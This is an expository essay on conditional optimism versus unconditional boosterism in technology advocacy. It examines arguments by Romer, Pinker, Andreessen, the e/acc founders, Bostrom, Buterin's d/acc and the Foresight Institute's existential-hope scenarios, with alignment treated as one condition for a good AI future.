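# Conditional Optimism and Unconditional Boosterism in Technology Advocacy

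## What makes optimism about a technology conditional?

Optimism about a technology is conditional when it holds that the technology can bring a good future if people do certain stated things. For example, a conditional optimist might say that AI could end most infectious disease if researchers learn to make AI systems reliably pursue what their users intend. Boosterism is the promotion of a technology by promising its benefits without stating what they depend on, as in the claim that "AI will end most infectious disease."

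Many recent examples come from arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A common condition in these arguments is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement for developing technology, above all AI, as fast as possible, and its supporters tend to resist conditions. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, builds conditions into his own programme, d/acc, which would speed up technologies that defend people and spread power. The term "conditional optimism" comes from a discussion among economists about metal and oil prices.

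### Romer's distinction

Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, arrived at the term "conditional optimism" in 2016, at a meeting of the US National Bureau of Economic Research where he was discussing a paper. The paper, *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology, and Endogenous Growth* (Stuermer and Schwerhoff, 2016), reported that the real prices of crude oil and five major metals show no long-run trend in data going back as far as 1792, even though the world has extracted more and more of them.

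Stuermer and Schwerhoff explain that firms use up rich deposits and then pay for research into working poorer ones. The average ore grade of copper mines, for example, has fallen from about twenty percent 5,000 years ago to below one percent now. The research yields less with each step down in grade, but the earth's crust holds exponentially more metal at low grades than at high ones. In their model the two effects cancel, so the cost of adding a tonne to usable reserves stays constant, as does the price. They concede that the literature on price trends is not conclusive, and their model leaves out the harm from extraction.

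In *Conditional Optimism*, Romer recalls being asked at a meeting how his optimism fitted with the risk of harmful climate change. He accepted the premise of the question but denied that optimism has to mean complacency. He compares complacent optimism to the feeling of a child waiting for presents, and conditional optimism to the feeling of a child planning a treehouse, who thinks it could be splendid if there were wood and nails and some other children helped.

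Romer based his preference for conditional optimism on growth theory. In the models of endogenous growth that he helped to found, technology improves because of things people do. This progress takes resources, though the benefits are so large by comparison that it seems free. Policy therefore matters more in these models than in traditional ones, because a bad policy can underfund useful research or put a lot of money into harmful research.

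He then spelled out the condition and the result for the climate. The market price of fossil fuel is too low because nobody pays for the greenhouse gases. As long as that is true, a cheaper way of extracting oil makes things worse. Romer's condition is that governments adopt policies that "start modestly and grow over time" and steer innovation toward beneficial discoveries. His example is a greenhouse gas tax that starts very low, with a firm commitment to raise it, so that innovators immediately look for ways never to pay it. If governments do this, he concludes, people can end extreme poverty, raise living standards for everyone, and start to reduce the damage to the natural environment, perhaps later undoing some of it.

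The argument is weakest where it moves from mining to energy. Resource prices are decent evidence that firms kept finding better extraction methods even without the prospect of higher prices. Romer takes this, together with "almost every other domain where we've looked carefully", to show that small incentives produce a lot of innovation, and he expects the same of low-carbon technology. He may well be right, but two centuries of copper prices don't establish it. He is less optimistic about the condition itself. He is willing to bet that other countries would follow fairly easily once the United States took the lead, but he thinks that getting it to do so "will be difficult".

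### Pinker and Crawford

The psychologist Steven Pinker brought Romer's example of the two children to a much larger readership in 2018, in his book *Enlightenment Now* and in an essay adapted from it, the Breakthrough Institute's *Enlightenment Environmentalism*. He writes that people sometimes ask him whether humanity will rise to the challenge of climate change. He thinks it will, and he separately makes the conditional claim that people can solve the problem if they sustain prosperity, wisely regulated markets, international governance and investment in science and technology. In an interview, Pacific Standard's *Steven Pinker's Radical Brand of 'Contingent Optimism'*, he named more specific measures: low-carbon energy, including nuclear power, and a price on carbon emissions.

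The general version is harder to use than Romer's tax. Anyone can check whether a government has passed a rising carbon tax, but it is much less clear what would count as a failure to sustain the "benevolent forces of modernity", Pinker's phrase for the whole list. If nobody could tell when the condition had failed, it hardly limits the promise.

Pinker considers what to do if the condition is met too late. The fuller book chapter, which circulates separately as *Pinker on the Environment* (2019), describes a last resort, a moderate and temporary programme of reflecting some sunlight away from the earth to give people more time to cut emissions. *It's the Technology, Stupid*, the Breakthrough Institute's reply to his essay, also argues that there "should always be a Plan B", and that adapting to a warmer climate becomes relatively more important if few of the hoped-for technologies materialise.

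Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that promotes a culture of progress, makes a related distinction in *Descriptive vs. prescriptive optimism* (The Roots of Progress). Descriptive optimism means expecting things to go well, while prescriptive optimism means deciding to work to make them go well, whatever one expects. Crawford was mildly optimistic in the descriptive sense about the effort against the coronavirus and fairly pessimistic about American politics, but he considered himself a prescriptive optimist throughout.

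Crawford's prescriptive optimism differs from Romer's conditional optimism because it is a resolution, which a person can make even while thinking the odds are terrible. Romer's conditional optimist makes a claim about the world, that the treehouse will go up given wood, nails and helpers, and this claim can be false. Crawford connects the two ideas in an interview with Adam Thierer, a policy analyst. Progress "isn't automatic or inevitable", Crawford says in Thierer's *A Case for Innovation and Optimism*; it takes choice and effort, and it requires people to believe that progress is possible and desirable. On that view, optimism is itself one of the conditions for progress, so an advocate has a motive to sound hopeful regardless of the evidence.

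### "If" and "only if", "could" and "will"

Someone who holds that AGI will turn out well only if developers solve alignment is treating alignment as necessary. They are not claiming that it is sufficient, since a perfectly aligned system could still serve a tyrant. Similarly, "Only if the children get wood will they have a treehouse" is more plausible than "If the children get wood, they will have a treehouse," because they also need nails and help.

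In a 2018 radio interview, published as *Why Nobel Prize winner Paul Romer sees the economy* (Brancaccio and Mehta, 2018), Romer said there are new things to do in education, the labour market and energy. As long as people do them, he said, everything "really can turn out fine", and if they don't, "we're going to be disappointed". He is firmer about what follows from failure ("going to be") than about what follows from success ("can").

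Someone who says a technology "can" or "could" bring about a good outcome claims only that the outcome is possible, while someone who says it "will" claims that the outcome is going to happen. In *Techno-Optimism*, a philosophical analysis of the view that technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad, Danaher grades optimists by how likely they think the good outcome is. A strong optimist about the future holds that it is necessary or highly probable, and a weak one that it is merely possible, perhaps with a good deal of hard work and luck. Danaher opens with a remark that Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, made about climate change in 2019. When people get determined and set strong goals, Bezos said, "you can invent your way out of any box." A few seconds later he said, "I'm sure we're going to do it." The first statement has a condition and a "can", and the second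 has neither. This change from a conditional claim to an unconditional one can be called slippage, and it can happen as other people repeat a claim or, as here, within one speaker's answer.

A little probability makes the cost of the slip visible. Write C for the condition and "good" for the promised outcome. Then

$$P(\text{good}) = P(\text{good}\mid C)\,P(C) + P(\text{good}\mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)$$

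where P(good | C) is the probability of the good outcome given that the condition holds. Take some invented numbers. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 0.9 when the condition holds and 0.1 when it fails, and the chance that it holds is 0.4. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. An advocate who says "this will very probably go well" on the strength of the 0.9 has more than doubled the true figure, and has done it without stating anything false about what happens when C holds.

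Strict "if" and "only if" claims are limiting cases of the formula. A strict "if C, then good" claim sets P(good | C) to 1, so the overall chance of a good outcome is at least P(C). A strict "only if C" claim sets P(good | not C) to 0, so the overall chance is at most P(C). Real claims about technology rarely take either strict form.

Several conditions together are less likely to hold than any one of them. Pinker's list has four items. If each had a 0.8 chance of holding, and they were independent, all four would hold with probability of about 0.41. (They probably aren't independent. Prosperous countries can more easily afford science, for instance, and that would push the figure up.)

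The formula also helps identify what people disagree about. Some doubt that the condition will come true, as Romer did about American leadership. Others doubt that the good outcome would follow even if it did. Michael Grubb, in *A response to economists who doubt our capacity to decarbonize*, borrows Romer's term for a dispute of this sort. Two teams of economists had concluded from past rates of decline in energy use or carbon intensity that the goals of the Paris climate agreement were implausible. Grubb replied that they were measuring the wrong thing. New technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, so the old industry declines slowly at first and then much faster. In his illustration, it declines by 5% a year when the new technology has about a fifth of the market, and by more than 20% a year near the end. The curve is stylised, with parameters chosen to resemble past energy transitions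 and the recent growth of renewables. It shows that slow decline so far does not rule out fast decline later, but not that fast decline will come, and Grubb lists policy among the "conditionals".

A third dispute concerns P(good | not C). If the 0.1 in the example were 0.8, the overall chance would rise to 0.84, and the condition would hardly matter because making it certain would add only 0.06. So a person can reject a condition without being careless about the outcome, if there are grounds to think things will go well regardless.

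Advocates often look to history for support, and some conclude from past technologies that technological change eventually benefits everyone. MIT Sloan's *What is techno-optimism?* contrasts this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that deliberate decisions determined who gained and who lost. Romer similarly replies that the twentieth century turned out fine because people did things to make sure it would. But a run of successes in which the condition C held is evidence about P(good | C) and almost no evidence about P(good | not C). Estimating the second probability requires cases where people neglected the condition, and neither a list of successes nor Romer's remark provides them.

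The formula can also overstate the benefit of deliberately bringing a condition about, because P(good | C) covers every case where the condition holds, whatever the reason. A country that passes a carbon tax may also have a competent government and a public that cares about the climate, and some of the benefit may come from those. Pushing the same tax through elsewhere could then achieve less.

### Three kinds of condition

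Some optimism depends on conditions stipulated for an exercise. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran a *Worldbuilding competition* in which entrants constructed a detailed imaginary world of 2045. The rules included that AGI had existed for at least five years, that there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and that the world was not dystopian. Entrants could accept these conditions without believing them. On *Imagine a World*, the institute's podcast about the contest, one speaker called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as in the speaker's own story and still be handled carefully enough for people to have a real chance of survival. The rule against dystopia also puts part of the good outcome into the condition. If the condition already includes "things went well", the probability of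 a good outcome given that condition is high by construction and is no evidence for the technology.

Some conditions, such as alignment, have to be brought about by someone. Romer's example is the American high school movement. A century ago, people feared that mechanisation would destroy jobs. In Romer's account, the response was a drive to give everybody a high-school education so that they could do the new jobs, rather than a complacent assumption that things would work out. He offers this as an illustration in an interview, without evidence on how workers would have fared otherwise. For a condition of this kind, it makes sense to ask who will do the work, who will pay and how far along they are.

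Optimism about technology can depend on which technologies people choose to build. Romer describes fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas from rock, as an amazing feat of discovery, but not the most important kind, given what burning oil and gas does to the atmosphere. The same effort spent on solar power would have kept its price falling. He says it is wrong to concentrate on "stepping on the gas" when the economy needs steering. This kind of condition concerns which projects get money and talent more than how much innovation there should be, so people whose projects lose out oppose it. Buterin's d/acc sets such a condition by favouring defensive technologies.

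The same words can express different kinds of condition depending on the context. A contest entry takes "AGI is handled well" as a premise, while researchers in an alignment laboratory are still working to make it true. Reading the entry as a forecast mistakes its premise for an estimate of how likely that outcome is.

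## What do accelerationists promise, and why do they resist conditions?

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, through the firm. That October he published a manifesto against most of the conditions that people put on technology. Its list of "patron saints" includes Paul Romer, who gave conditional optimism its name. The list opens with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, two accounts from the early e/acc movement. "Beff Jezos" is Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a company called Extropic. He announced the movement in a tweet in May 2022, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts.

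### What Andreessen promises

Fortune (2023) quotes a prediction from Andreessen's June essay that productivity growth "will accelerate dramatically" thanks to AI, bringing new industries, new jobs, higher wages and "heightened material prosperity across the planet". Andreessen (2023) goes further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he says he believes the population can easily grow to 50 billion or more, and far beyond that as people settle other planets. Jones (2023) noted that Andreessen treats settling other planets as a matter of "when", not "if".

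Both texts contain many conditions, though. Andreessen writes that AI can save lives "if we let it", and that the economy enters a "perpetual upward cycle that never ends" if governments let markets function normally and let technology in freely. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summed up the June essay as a yes, "if we follow these rules". So Andreessen is not quite a booster in the strict sense. But most of his conditions are that other people not interfere, while Romer's is that a government pass a tax. Andreessen also relies on some unstated conditions.

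| Andreessen's claim | Condition he states | Condition he leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and wages keep rising | Free markets, and free introduction of technology | People can still do some work as cheaply as machines, or live well on less pay |
| Everyone gets the technology and most of its value | AI companies face a free market | No company pulls so far ahead that competition ends |
| AI makes the world safer from criminals and terrorists | People put major effort into defensive uses | Defence keeps up with attack |
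| AI saves lives | "If we let it" | The systems work, and save more people than they harm |
| AI will not decide to kill people | None | People can control the systems they build |

Only the last claim comes with no condition. Andreessen calls the fear of AI killing everyone a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code, isn't alive, and therefore doesn't want anything. But people who worry about alignment worry about what a capable system would do in pursuit of an objective, and a system can pursue an objective without being alive, as a chess program does when it chooses moves that help it win.

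His most careful argument is about wages. He says technology lets firms produce more with less, so prices fall, and people spend what they save, which creates new jobs. It also raises what an extra hour of work produces, and employers pay workers according to that. Even if machines replaced all existing labour, he argues, prices would fall to virtually zero, and entrepreneurs would hire both people and AI to meet the new demand. In the manifesto, he adds David Ricardo's idea of comparative advantage. Even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, because doing everything themselves would leave less time for their most valuable work.

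Comparative advantage gives people something to do, but it doesn't guarantee a good wage. If an AI system can do any hour of office work for a dollar, and companies can run as many copies as they like, no employer will pay a person much more than a dollar for the same hour. That dollar might buy a great deal once AI has made most things cheap, but that depends on energy and materials getting cheap too. Andreessen wants energy to become "too cheap to meter", but this is a further condition, and by his own account bad ideas have blocked the obvious way to meet it, nuclear fission, for decades.

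To show that the gains will spread, he cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its value and society gets the rest. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, however, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) writes that the makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He argues that when inventors keep so little of the benefit, companies underinvest in some of the things society most needs, including safety. He also doubts that rival AI developers would stay level, since in information industries the winner very often takes all or most of the market.

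### What the e/acc founders promise

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on the Beff Jezos newsletter, the founders of e/acc argue from physics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture free energy and turn it into entropy. In their account, life does this, intelligent life does it better, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. The movement aims to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

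They promise that civilisation and intelligence will grow, which isn't the same as promising that human beings will do well. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that consciousness will have to move to non-biological forms to reach the stars. Andreessen, by contrast, says that the "techno-capital machine" of markets and technology "may be the most pro-human thing there is".

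The founders' version also has unstated conditions. They say nobody need worry about intelligent "zombies" with no inner experience, because conscious minds will outcompete them. But if consciousness gives no such advantage, the same process could fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing. The founders also assume that what the universe favours is good. A reader replied to their post with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but instead explains how useful the nutrients in her body will be to the soil.

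It is also unclear whether the founders think anyone could prevent this future. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes the movement's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". If that's true, neither conditions nor the campaign against regulation matters. In their notes, though, the founders say that over-regulation "slows down progress". They can hold both views if people can change only the speed of progress, so their case depends heavily on the argument about delay.

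### The cost of delay

Andreessen writes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and calls deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He thinks that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI can fix scores of common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. The argument has force even without the word "murder". Nielsen quotes Vitalik Buterin, who does put conditions on AI, as agreeing that the costs of even a decade's delay to technology are "incredibly high".

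Some rough arithmetic shows what the argument depends on. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a safety condition holds it up by one year. The delay costs 6 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, it saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than

$$\frac{6\ \text{million}}{8\ \text{billion}} = 0.075\%$$

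If AI would prevent every death, the threshold rises to 0.75%. This calculation treats all deaths alike and ignores future generations. The one-tenth figure is invented, and Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* points out that the benefits accelerationists cite are themselves "hypothetical".

Andreessen can say that no delay is worth it because he thinks the risk being reduced is zero. That depends on his claim that AI can't want to kill anyone, and someone who rejects this claim has to weigh the harm of delay against the reduction in risk. He also writes of "any" deceleration, but a rule that made developers test their largest models for longer need not delay a program that reads X-rays.

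In its policy newsletter, a16z makes a milder version of the case, arguing that overly broad state laws that slow AI development make the technology's benefits "harder to reach". The firm wants a consistent national framework instead.

### Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated a far larger loss from delay in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He supposed that people could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, with around 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at a time. If each life lasted a hundred years, every century of delay would forfeit 10²³ lives, or tens of trillions per second. If people could instead run minds on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10³⁸ lives per century.

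A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible, whoever has it, might conclude that nothing matters more than speed. Bostrom concluded that safety matters much more. Say that the settled future would last T years and that p is the chance of people ever reaching it. A delay of t years loses t of those years, but if people use the delay to raise the chance by Δp, the expected number of good years changes from pT to (p + Δp)(T − t). The delay is worth it when

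$$t < \frac{\Delta p}{p+\Delta p}\,T$$

Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years and a safe outcome is already almost certain, raising its probability by one percentage point would justify a delay of almost 10 million years. If a safe outcome is less likely to begin with, the same gain would justify an even longer delay. Bostrom estimated that a one-point gain would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Nobody is proposing to delay AI for nearly that long, so on this view even a tiny gain in safety outweighs any realistic delay.

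This reasoning gives full weight to people who don't exist yet. Bostrom also considered a utilitarian who counts only people already alive. For that utilitarian, speed matters as well as safety, because many of those people will die before the technology arrives. In 2026 he returned to this question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Counting only existing people, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. That is much closer to the accelerationists' position than his 2003 conclusion was, though it still includes a pause for safety.

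Andreessen's two essays and the e/acc founders' notes never cite Bostrom, so they don't quote the first half of *Astronomical Waste* and leave out the second. But Andreessen does list names for a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, and the first is "existential risk", the term Bostrom made popular.

### Conditions as a veto

Andreessen also thinks conditions work as a veto. In the June essay he asks people who fear extinction what would falsify their hypothesis, and how anyone would know when danger was near. The usual answer, he says, is "You can't prove it won't happen!" No developer could satisfy a condition like that. He makes the same complaint about the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until there is good evidence it is safe. He says it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire, and he blames it for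 the failure to build nuclear power on a large scale.

This is a good argument against vague conditions, including Pinker's "benevolent forces of modernity". It is much weaker against a condition that anyone can check, such as a named test with a pass mark agreed beforehand.

Marc Andreessen argues that people who profit from restrictions tend to end up controlling them. Borrowing from the history of Prohibition in the United States, he divides reformers into "Baptists", who sincerely want a ban, and "Bootleggers", who profit from it. He says Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks are now much larger. He expects AI regulation to go the same way. In a podcast reported by Fortune (2023), he said big companies want "a government-protected cartel", with rules that only firms with many lawyers could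 follow.

Regulatory capture is a danger, and a reason to prefer rules that small companies can afford to follow. But that risk doesn't make a condition false, since AI could be unsafe without alignment even if every company that says so hopes for a cartel. Andreessen's suspicion of motives also applies to him. He writes that anyone who is paid a salary to foster AI panic is "probably a Bootlegger", but his own firm invests in AI companies.

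He does accept some rules. He wants the police to enforce existing laws against crimes committed with AI, and governments to ban any new bad use that comes to light. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, discussed the firm's core principle of regulating harmful uses of AI and leaving research and development alone. This approach suits fraud, where there is a culprit to find and the damage is usually limited, but not a catastrophe, which could leave no working court in which to prosecute anyone.

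### False alarms

According to Andreessen, every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic. People have feared for their jobs since the mechanical loom, including over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. False alarms can also do harm. Buterin argues that the "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s, which predicted that growing population and industry would exhaust the earth's resources, helped inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilisations in India.

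Andreessen concedes that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to fear. But his argument requires the alarms to have been false, and some of them weren't. Nielsen grew up expecting humanity to suffer terribly from acid rain, the hole in the ozone layer and several other threats. A good outcome for the ozone layer was conditional on action, and governments acted by adopting the Vienna and Montreal protocols. Someone who looks only at the outcome would count the ozone warning as one more failed prediction of doom.

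The record on jobs is better evidence for Andreessen, since he can point to many separate waves of technology. But the machines in each wave took over only part of what people do, and he is using that record to predict the effects of a technology that might do all of it.

### Competition and planning

The deepest disagreement is over how societies find and fix mistakes. Andreessen relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among buyers and sellers and that no central planner can gather it. The founders of e/acc put the same thought in the language of control theory. Regulators, they say, work from crude models of a chaotic system that they can only partly observe. If the people at the top are corrupt, everything below them fails too. The founders also appeal to a theorem by the biologist R. A. Fisher, which they state as

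$$\frac{d\bar{w}}{dt} \propto \operatorname{Var}(w)$$

Here w is the fitness of each member of a population and w̄ is the average fitness. The more fitness varies among the members, the faster the average improves. Accelerationists conclude that a society which lets people try many things will in time outperform one that imposes a plan.

Much of this is right. Nobody in 1990 could have written sensible rules for social media, and a condition that planners fix in advance can easily turn out to be wrong. But fitness in Fisher's theorem means success at reproducing, and the closest equivalent in a market is making money and being copied. Asbestos and leaded fuel did very well by that measure. Nielsen lists asbestos, lead and ozone-damaging chemicals among the technologies people chose to give up or restrict, and notes that people are quite good at this even when an enormously profitable industry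 is at stake.

Trial and error also works only if someone survives the errors. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and would be trivial to make if people knew how. If any exist, competition would help people find them sooner, and there might be no chance to learn from the first mistake. Nobody knows whether any exist. If none do, the case for letting people experiment is much stronger.

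### Verdon and Buterin

Verdon and Buterin debated this in person in 2026. a16z crypto released the debate in March as *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), and a16z republished it in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*. Eddy Lazzarin, chief technology officer of a16z's crypto arm, hosted it with Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs. They asked whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, whether to slow it down, and how open source and decentralisation affect who benefits. In the show's summary, e/acc holds that "progress is the only path forward", while d/acc wants to "accelerate, but carefully, or risk losing control".

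Verdon and Buterin had already argued in print for faster technological progress and against concentrated power. Verdon objects that top-down control fails when the people in charge are corrupt, and Buterin criticizes plans to save the world that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". They disagree about whether the market will choose the right technologies unaided. Verdon and his co-founders write of "having faith" in the process of adaptation, and would let the free market find uses for each new technology. Buterin thinks people have to choose the direction deliberately, because the pursuit of profit won't automatically lead to the right one.

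## What do existential-hope writers say a good future depends on?

Writers on "existential hope" share Buterin's view that people must choose a direction for technology. The term comes from a short paper written mainly to define existential risk.

### Risk and hope as changes in expected value

Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth's intelligent life too early, or to destroy permanently and drastically its potential for a good future. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a case that this definition doesn't settle, in which a totalitarian regime takes control of the earth and people have only a slight chance of ever escaping. It seems wrong to say this isn't an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to avoid it as any other. But if it is one, and people do later escape, then the loss wasn't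 permanent.

Their solution is to use expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability and adding up the results. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. An "existential eucatastrophe" is an event that leaves much more expected value than before, and existential hope is the chance of such an event. "Eucatastrophe" is J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale.

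For example, suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, every other future is worth nothing, and people have an even chance of flourishing. The expected value is 50. Then the regime takes over, leaving a one in ten chance that people escape and regain their even chance of flourishing. The expected value falls to 0.1 × 50 = 5, a loss of 90%, so this is an existential catastrophe. If the last means of escape disappears, the expected value falls to 0, which is a second catastrophe. If people escape instead, it rises from 5 to 50, which is a eucatastrophe.

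Existential hope doesn't require anyone to expect a good future. People living under a regime they will probably never escape still have an existential hope. An event can also multiply expected value by more when the outlook is bad. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call getting past any "great filter", a step that life or a civilisation is unlikely to survive, a eucatastrophe.

The definition is hard to apply. Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't say how much more counts as "much more", and they have objective probabilities in mind, which nobody knows for the future of civilisation. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, accepts that existential catastrophe has a natural inverse, but treats the practical usefulness of that inverse as a separate question.

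In *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause*, Cotton-Barratt suggests that people could aim for governments that think further ahead and a society in which it is normal to care about avoiding suffering. He notes that some of the benefit of better government might come from lower existential risk afterwards. The post announcing the paper *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* also counts trying to build a safe AI as a way to increase existential hope. Alignment can therefore be both a protection against catastrophe and a condition for a very good future.

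### The Existential Hope programme

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit founded in the 1980s to support beneficial uses of powerful technologies, runs a programme called Existential Hope. The institute's *Six Hopeful Visions of the Future* (2023), a podcast episode page, gives the programme two aims, which are to collect "positive and possible scenarios" so that more people will commit to creating a better future, and to map the developments and challenges on the way there. The second aim involves identifying what a good future depends on. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the 2022 worldbuilding contest, has recommended a grant of $485,000 to expand the programme, according to its page *Foresight Institute* (2026).

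The six visions come from a one-day workshop in San Francisco in February 2023, and *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) presents each as a scenario of about a page or less. Two describe obstacles. In "Epistemic Revolution", AI lets people learn much faster, but they have to protect their privacy and stop a few people from controlling the technology. "Flying Cows", a world of unlimited clean energy and flying electric bicycles, lists climate change and corporate control of AI as "massive challenges" to overcome first. In a third scenario, AI helps people act on their deeper values, and society has to make sure it is aligned with those values.

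There is much less detail in the other three about how people get there. In "Good Singularity", technology keeps advancing "in alignment with human values". The participants suggest some signs of progress after ten years, such as fewer wars and higher approval ratings for Congress, but don't explain how anyone solves alignment. In "Human-AI Partnership/Paretotopia", AGI and clean energy have already produced abundance, and AI mediates between communities. In "Multigenerational Habitat in Space", society has likewise "developed" a cheap and abundant source of energy, with no explanation of how.

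"Good Singularity" doesn't say whether the workshop participants were assuming that alignment works or predicting that it will. They may have been assuming it, and a page of workshop notes is too short to contain a research plan.

The programme also wants hopeful ideas to be memorable. When Existential Hope announced a $10,000 prize for memes, it noted that most common reference points for the future are dystopian, such as *1984* and the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. It wanted equally compelling reference points for positive futures, and its examples included "no infectious disease" and "solved aging". Phrases this short leave little room to state the conditions a good future depends on.

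In May 2026 the programme opened the AI Futures Challenge, a contest "to map AI futures worth building" (Existential Hope, 2026). Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* instructed entrants to "imagine a future where AI has gone right." Anyone aged 16 or over could enter, alone or in a team, after taking a free 90-minute course. Entrants could use AI tools. The deadline was 30 June, with winners due in mid-July. The prizes totalled $10,000, with $5,000 for the best overall world and $1,000 for each of five categories, such as best institution and most inspiring vision.

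The stipulation that "AI has gone right" already assumes much of the good outcome. The judging criteria partly make up for this. Besides imagination, coherence and hopefulness, the judges wanted ambition "grounded in reality", meaning that a reader could trace a path from today to the imagined world. An entrant who took this seriously would have to explain how AI went right. But the published criteria don't rule out tracing a path only for energy or schools and assuming that alignment was solved.

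Summaries of the contest entries tend to describe the finished world. Existential Hope's *Rising Choir*, a podcast summary of the runner-up in an earlier contest, describes a world in 2045 with a humanoid robot in every household and abundant energy from solar power and batteries. The introduction raises the question of what people can do now to reach such outcomes, but the description that follows doesn't answer it.

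### AI Pathways

The programme gave conditions a much larger place in two long scenarios published in August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing experts and taking several rounds of comments. Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* introduces the first as a world of "Tool AI", meaning advanced, controllable and often narrow systems that speed up progress without replacing human judgement. The second is a d/acc world. Buterin was among the contributors to the d/acc scenario, and Cotton-Barratt contributed to the Tool AI one.

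| | Tool AI | d/acc |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be true | Tools with little agency can deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI | Bottom-up coordination can drive progress in science, government and infrastructure |
| What people have to do | Build bigger and better tools, and hold back from autonomous agents | Build systems that protect privacy and withstand shocks, with defence included from the start |
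| Difficulties raised by the project | Incentives, liability, and whether anyone can make it happen | The trade-offs of decentralisation, and making a deliberately plural idea concrete |

The Tool AI scenario depends on tools being useful enough and on developers choosing not to build autonomous AGI. Either condition could fail even if the other holds. If tools turn out to be good enough to cure most diseases but one company builds autonomous AGI anyway, people get the benefits of tools along with the dangers of AGI. If every developer holds back but tools turn out to be much less useful than AGI would have been, Andreessen's argument about delay applies, because some people will die of diseases that AGI could have cured.

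The choice is probably the harder condition to meet. A company that sells an agent able to do a whole job can charge for the whole job, so it has a reason to make its systems more autonomous. A company that refuses to build such agents may lose customers without making the world much safer, because its rivals can build them. When Foresight Institute launched the scenarios, it also released a podcast in which it asked Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute and the forecasting platform Metaculus, to "stress test" Tool AI on its incentives and plausibility.

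Decentralisation has a different problem, which is that giving many people powerful tools makes it harder for one government or company to dominate everyone else, but also harder to stop somebody from misusing them. In an interview with Erkers, the Future of Life Institute discussed the trade-offs of decentralisation and between safety and speed, and asked how people could combine the two pathways. They are partly compatible, since a tool that finds security flaws in software can be both limited in agency and defensive. But a limit on autonomous agents has to apply to every developer, and the most obvious way to enforce it is through the kind of central authority that d/acc's supporters distrust.

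Foresight says it designed each scenario to be "plausible given specific conditions". It is claiming that each scenario could happen if its conditions held, which leaves open how likely those conditions are. For example, a scenario in which every developer agrees to build only tools could be coherent and still have almost no chance of happening.

To address this gap, Foresight worked with Metaculus to write forecasting questions about important milestones in each scenario, which stay open until 2030. The forecasts help to estimate P(C), the chance that the condition holds. If forecasters give a milestone a 5% chance, readers know that the scenario depends on something unlikely. The questions help less with P(good | C), because a milestone can be reached without bringing the promised benefits. A $5,000 prize for the eight contributors with the best comments also rewarded people for explaining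 their reasoning.

### Where the conditions appear

Foresight put a condition where everyone sees it, in the title of a podcast episode with Richard Mallah, then director of AI projects at the Future of Life Institute. The episode is called *How Aligned AI Could Help Us Create A Flourishing Future*. The condition is only one adjective, and without "aligned" the title would apply to AI of any kind. The description raises doubt about whether the condition will hold. It opens by asking what the world could be "if we managed to get aligned AI", and then asks whether people are able to make such a future happen.

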